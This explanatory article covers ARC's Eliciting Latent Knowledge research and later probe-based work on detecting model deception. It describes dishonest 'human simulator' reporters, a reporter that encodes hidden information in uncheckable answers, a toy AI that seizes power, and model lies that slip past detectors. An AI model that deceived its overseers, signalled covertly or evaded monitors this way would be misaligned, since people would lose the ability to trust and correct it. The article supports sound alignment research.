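If the training examples can't separate the two reporters, developers might add a penalty that makes training less likely to produce the dishonest one. ARC tested such ideas on paper as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" looks for any consistent situation, however unlikely, in which the method would produce the dishonest reporter.

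One proposal is to penalise complicated reporters, because the translator should be simpler than the human simulator. The translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the human simulator needs a complete model of how people understand the world.

The breaker responds by making the predictor larger. The human model stays the same size, but translation can become more complicated. Suppose that describing human understanding takes 100 units of complexity. For a small predictor, translation might take 20, so the penalty would favour honesty. If a larger predictor represents the world as atoms, defining "a person in the room" might take 300, so the penalty would favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the atoms example isn't realistic, but thought that translation could already be quite complicated for existing models.

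Another proposal is to penalise reporters for waiting on the predictor's later computations. The predictor computes events roughly in the order they happen and produces the video last. A translator can report a theft as soon as the predictor has computed it. If the thief puts up a false screen that later tears, the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether people will see the tear.

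This fails if the thief tampers with the camera before taking the diamond. Once the thief has done this so well that nobody will ever notice, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though what will happen to it is not yet settled. A reporter can therefore answer sooner if it says "safe" whenever it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. The penalty would favour this reporter, which is dishonest in the case that matters, when the diamond is stolen and nobody notices.

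In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes for better ways to elicit latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) describes the problem as particularly hard when the AI's concepts are very different from human ones. ARC received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The prize-winning proposals survived the counterexamples ARC had listed so far, but ARC published new counterexamples to them.

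Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter's answers be required to change smoothly. Suppose a thief puts up a false screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The world has barely changed between the last two attempts, but the simulator's answer switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely alters the predictor's internal state but represents a large change in the world, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

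The most popular idea among the prizewinners was to reward the reporter for answers that help another AI, for example to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. The reporter could cheat by using its answers to questions people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon, as a code to pass as much information as possible to the other AI.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was surprised by the number and quality of the entries to its contest, but found that most explored approaches it had already considered. This overlap suggests that its researchers had covered the obvious ideas well. It is only weak evidence that no solution exists, since the contest lasted about two months and ARC judged proposals by trying to refute them on paper.

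### Had amplification and debate failed?

In the discussion under *My research methodology*, Christiano explained at the time that he had paused his theoretical work to help get applied work started. He said he was returning to theory, but "definitely not" because he now believed the algorithms weren't ready. That is close to denying that ARC's work was an admission that the 2018 methods had not worked.

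His account of the earlier years supports this. Until mid-2017, he thought that something like iterated amplification might work without too many big changes. By early 2018, he thought it needed more fundamental additions. The experiments on summarising books and on debates about physics, which might have discouraged him, came later. The debate experiments did add to his doubts, because Barnes found obfuscated arguments, which suggested that very large trees of argument would probably not work.

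Christiano discussed his concerns with colleagues at OpenAI, mainly Geoffrey Irving. He recalled that Irving was never as worried, partly because Irving wanted something good enough to work in practice while Christiano focused more on the worst case. Both had helped propose debate and knew about the same difficulties, but they disagreed about how much those difficulties mattered. This is probably the best evidence that the worst-case standard was more important than any failure.

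The limits of amplification did shape what Christiano worked on next. In *AMA*, an online question session in spring 2021, he listed the work he was proudest of, including a line of theory that ended in "a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification" and led to his project at the time. So the first reading is partly right, if "failed" means failing a theoretical test that covers every plausible kind of AI.

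ARC also kept amplification as part of a plan that Christiano and colleagues sketched. In their deliberately silly example, developers train an AI to make delicious cakes, and once it is clever enough, it seizes power to force everyone to rate its cakes ten out of ten. To avoid this, the developers would use amplification and imitative generalization to give people the knowledge the AI would have gained. Solving ELK would let people understand that knowledge well enough to tell, for instance, whether everyone in a predicted future was still alive. With this help, people would score possible futures, and the developers would train a new AI on those scores.

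In January 2023, Christiano still considered debate and recursive reward modelling plausible for mildly superhuman systems. In recursive reward modelling, people judge AI with the help of other AI systems that they trained in the same way. His view is consistent with a hopeful scenario in the ELK report, where such methods suffice for weaker AI and that AI then helps to solve the harder problem. ARC had not tried to answer the empirical question of whether this would work.

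Christiano adopted the stricter, worst-case standard partly in case his forecast of a continuous takeoff was wrong. He and his colleagues feared that a method that worked for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, before there was time to develop another, and that rapid progress would make this problem much worse. In 2021, he put the chance of a fast takeoff, as he defined it in economic terms, at about 25%.

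He also favored theory because describing one way an algorithm could fail takes much less time than running an experiment. He thought there was perhaps a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible story of failure. In the question session he gave "50-50" odds of finding an algorithm that looks on paper as if it should work, and said most people he knew were more doubtful but glad he was trying. He didn't expect theory to replace experiments, and thought there was a good chance, perhaps 50%, that theory would produce no big insights and only empirical work would matter.

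Wei Dai asked Christiano why the history of cryptography didn't make him more pessimistic, since systems with security proofs have turned out to be insecure. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe the attacks a proof doesn't cover, and that people mostly don't prioritize fixing them. This reply is less reassuring for ELK than for cryptography, because cryptographers can state precisely what they have proved, while ARC was working without a definition of knowledge.

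Even a perfect solution would have limits. In adamShimi's *Is ELK enough?* (2022), the direct translator sometimes answers "yes" wherever the diamond really is, even though the plan contains enough information to find out. This can happen if the predictor never has to work out where the diamond is because the video will look the same either way, and an honest reporter can't report what the model hasn't worked out. In a talk also called *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano made a more modest claim, that eliciting only the most straightforward knowledge would go much of the way towards using powerful AI safely.

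### From honest answers to explanations

ARC's researchers were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either solving ELK or understanding clearly why it is hard. Christiano gave a 25% chance of progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. By November 2022, ARC had a new approach but no solution. ARC was now looking for explanations of why a model behaves as it does, and no longer relied on training a reporter to be honest.

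The mathematical basis was *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. They wanted to formalize a kind of reasoning that gives good estimates without proof. Someone reasoning this way assumes that two quantities are unrelated until somebody points out a connection, and then revises the estimate.

Mathematicians reason in this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. Near one million, about 1 number in 13.8 is prime. If the two numbers were unrelated, both would be prime about 0.52% of the time. But if the first is odd, so is the second, which doubles the estimate to 1.05%. Accounting for divisibility by three lowers it to 0.79%, and accounting for divisibility by five lowers it to 0.74%. Continuing through the larger primes brings it to about 0.69%. This agrees well with actual counts, although nobody has proved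 that there are infinitely many twin primes.

ARC hoped to explain neural networks similarly, by assuming that their parts are unrelated and adding connections until the estimate matches what the network does. Christiano described a use for such explanations that he called **mechanistic anomaly detection**. Normally, the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is there. Researchers would find an explanation that accounts for this forecast across many trusted examples. If a new plan also led to a diamond on the screen, but the explanation didn't account for it, the system would raise an alarm.

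This avoids translating the AI's concepts into human ones, and no person has to understand the explanation. But an alarm only shows that something unusual is happening. A new lamp in the vault might also change why the camera shows a diamond, so a strict detector could reject many harmless plans.

The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* discusses this research as a new proof system that could solve alignment by explaining a model's behaviour. METR began as a team at ARC and became a separate organisation in 2023.

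In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton worked on a related problem in small language models, estimating how often a model produces a very rare output. If a model does something once in a million runs, 65,000 test runs have only about a 6% chance of showing it. Wu and Hilton compared methods that search for inputs likely to cause the output with methods that build a simple statistical model of the network's internal activity. Both did better than ordinary testing. The search methods did best, although the statistical methods were closer to what ARC hoped to develop.

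ARC then chose the more specific goal of estimating a network's average output from its internal structure, at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. Neyman wrote in November 2025 that ARC's theoretical progress that year was the fastest he had seen since he first worked there in 2022, and he attributed this mostly to the change of goal.

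AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks that ARC released in January 2026, shows more clearly how far ARC still has to go. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood one with 32 parameters, but they did not fully understand one with 432 despite substantial effort. GPT-3 was about 400 million times larger than the 432-parameter network. The comparison is a little unfair because a general method would not need people to understand each network by hand, but ARC has not yet explained a useful language model in the sense its plan requires.

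### Reading knowledge from a model's internal activity

Other researchers have tested ways to find out what existing models know. No published method meets the ELK report's standard, which requires a reporter that never gives a worse answer when the model clearly knows a better one, no matter how the model works internally. But many experiments show that a model can give a wrong answer while its internal activity reveals the right one.

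Most of them use a probe, a small model that learns to read a fact from a network's internal activity. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and three co-authors trained probes without telling them any correct answers. They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". If the probe gives these probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, training minimises

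[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when the probe is confident. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

Across six models, the probes were about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate when a misleading prompt made one model's answers up to 9.5 points less accurate.

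But many properties besides truth would satisfy this formula. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, showed in 2023 that a probe can find whichever yes-or-no property stands out most. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to the text, the probe often learned to predict her opinion. This is a small, real example of ARC's main worry, because the model represented both what was true and what Alice believed, and the training method could not distinguish between them.

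EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a project on the same problem. In 2023, Alex Mallen and other researchers there trained "quirky" models that made systematic errors whenever the prompt contained the name Bob. They then trained probes on prompts without the name and tested them on prompts with it.

They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A value of 0.5 means the probe does no better than guessing. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. On questions harder than those it was trained on, it recovered 75%.

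The second figure is especially relevant because it measures how well the simple strategy that the ELK report considered first worked, which was to train on easy questions and hope that honesty carries over to hard ones. It worked reasonably well here, which gives some support to people who expect ELK to be easy in practice. But the errors were artificial, and the researchers had trained the same models to answer correctly when Bob was absent. The truth might be less accessible in a model that had learned to deceive without being deliberately trained to.

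Mallen and colleagues also found that a form of mechanistic anomaly detection could flag untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.95. However, when EleutherAI researchers tested a wide range of detectors in 2025, none worked on every model and task, though some worked very well on particular tasks.

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, got better results with a larger model. Their probes read the activity of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, while it lied in role-play or concealed insider trading. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still didn't consider this a robust defence. That threshold would produce about 10,000 false alarms in a million honest conversations.

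Later in 2025, Kieron Kretschmar and three co-authors published *Liars' Bench*, a dataset of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. The detectors they tested, including probes, consistently missed certain kinds of lie, especially when nobody could tell from the conversation alone that the model was lying. An overseer most needs access to what a model knows in such cases. These cases may become more important if models' written reasoning gets harder to monitor, as OpenAI reported of GPT-6 Astra.

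The closest thing to ARC's reporter so far is probably the "activation oracle", which Adam Karvonen and colleagues described in December 2025. It is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's internal activity. It could recover information that further training had put into a model, even though the information did not appear in the text and the oracle had not been trained on activity from such a model. The researchers could check the answers because they knew what they had hidden. On a question nobody can check, they would still have to find out whether the oracle was translating the model's knowledge or giving an answer that people would find plausible.

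Callum Canavan and colleagues tested methods for this situation in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). Some methods learned from correct answers to easy questions, and others used no correct answers. Earlier tests had mostly used data in which truth was the most noticeable property, true and false examples were balanced, and every question had an answer the model could know. The researchers built datasets to remove each of these advantages. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.
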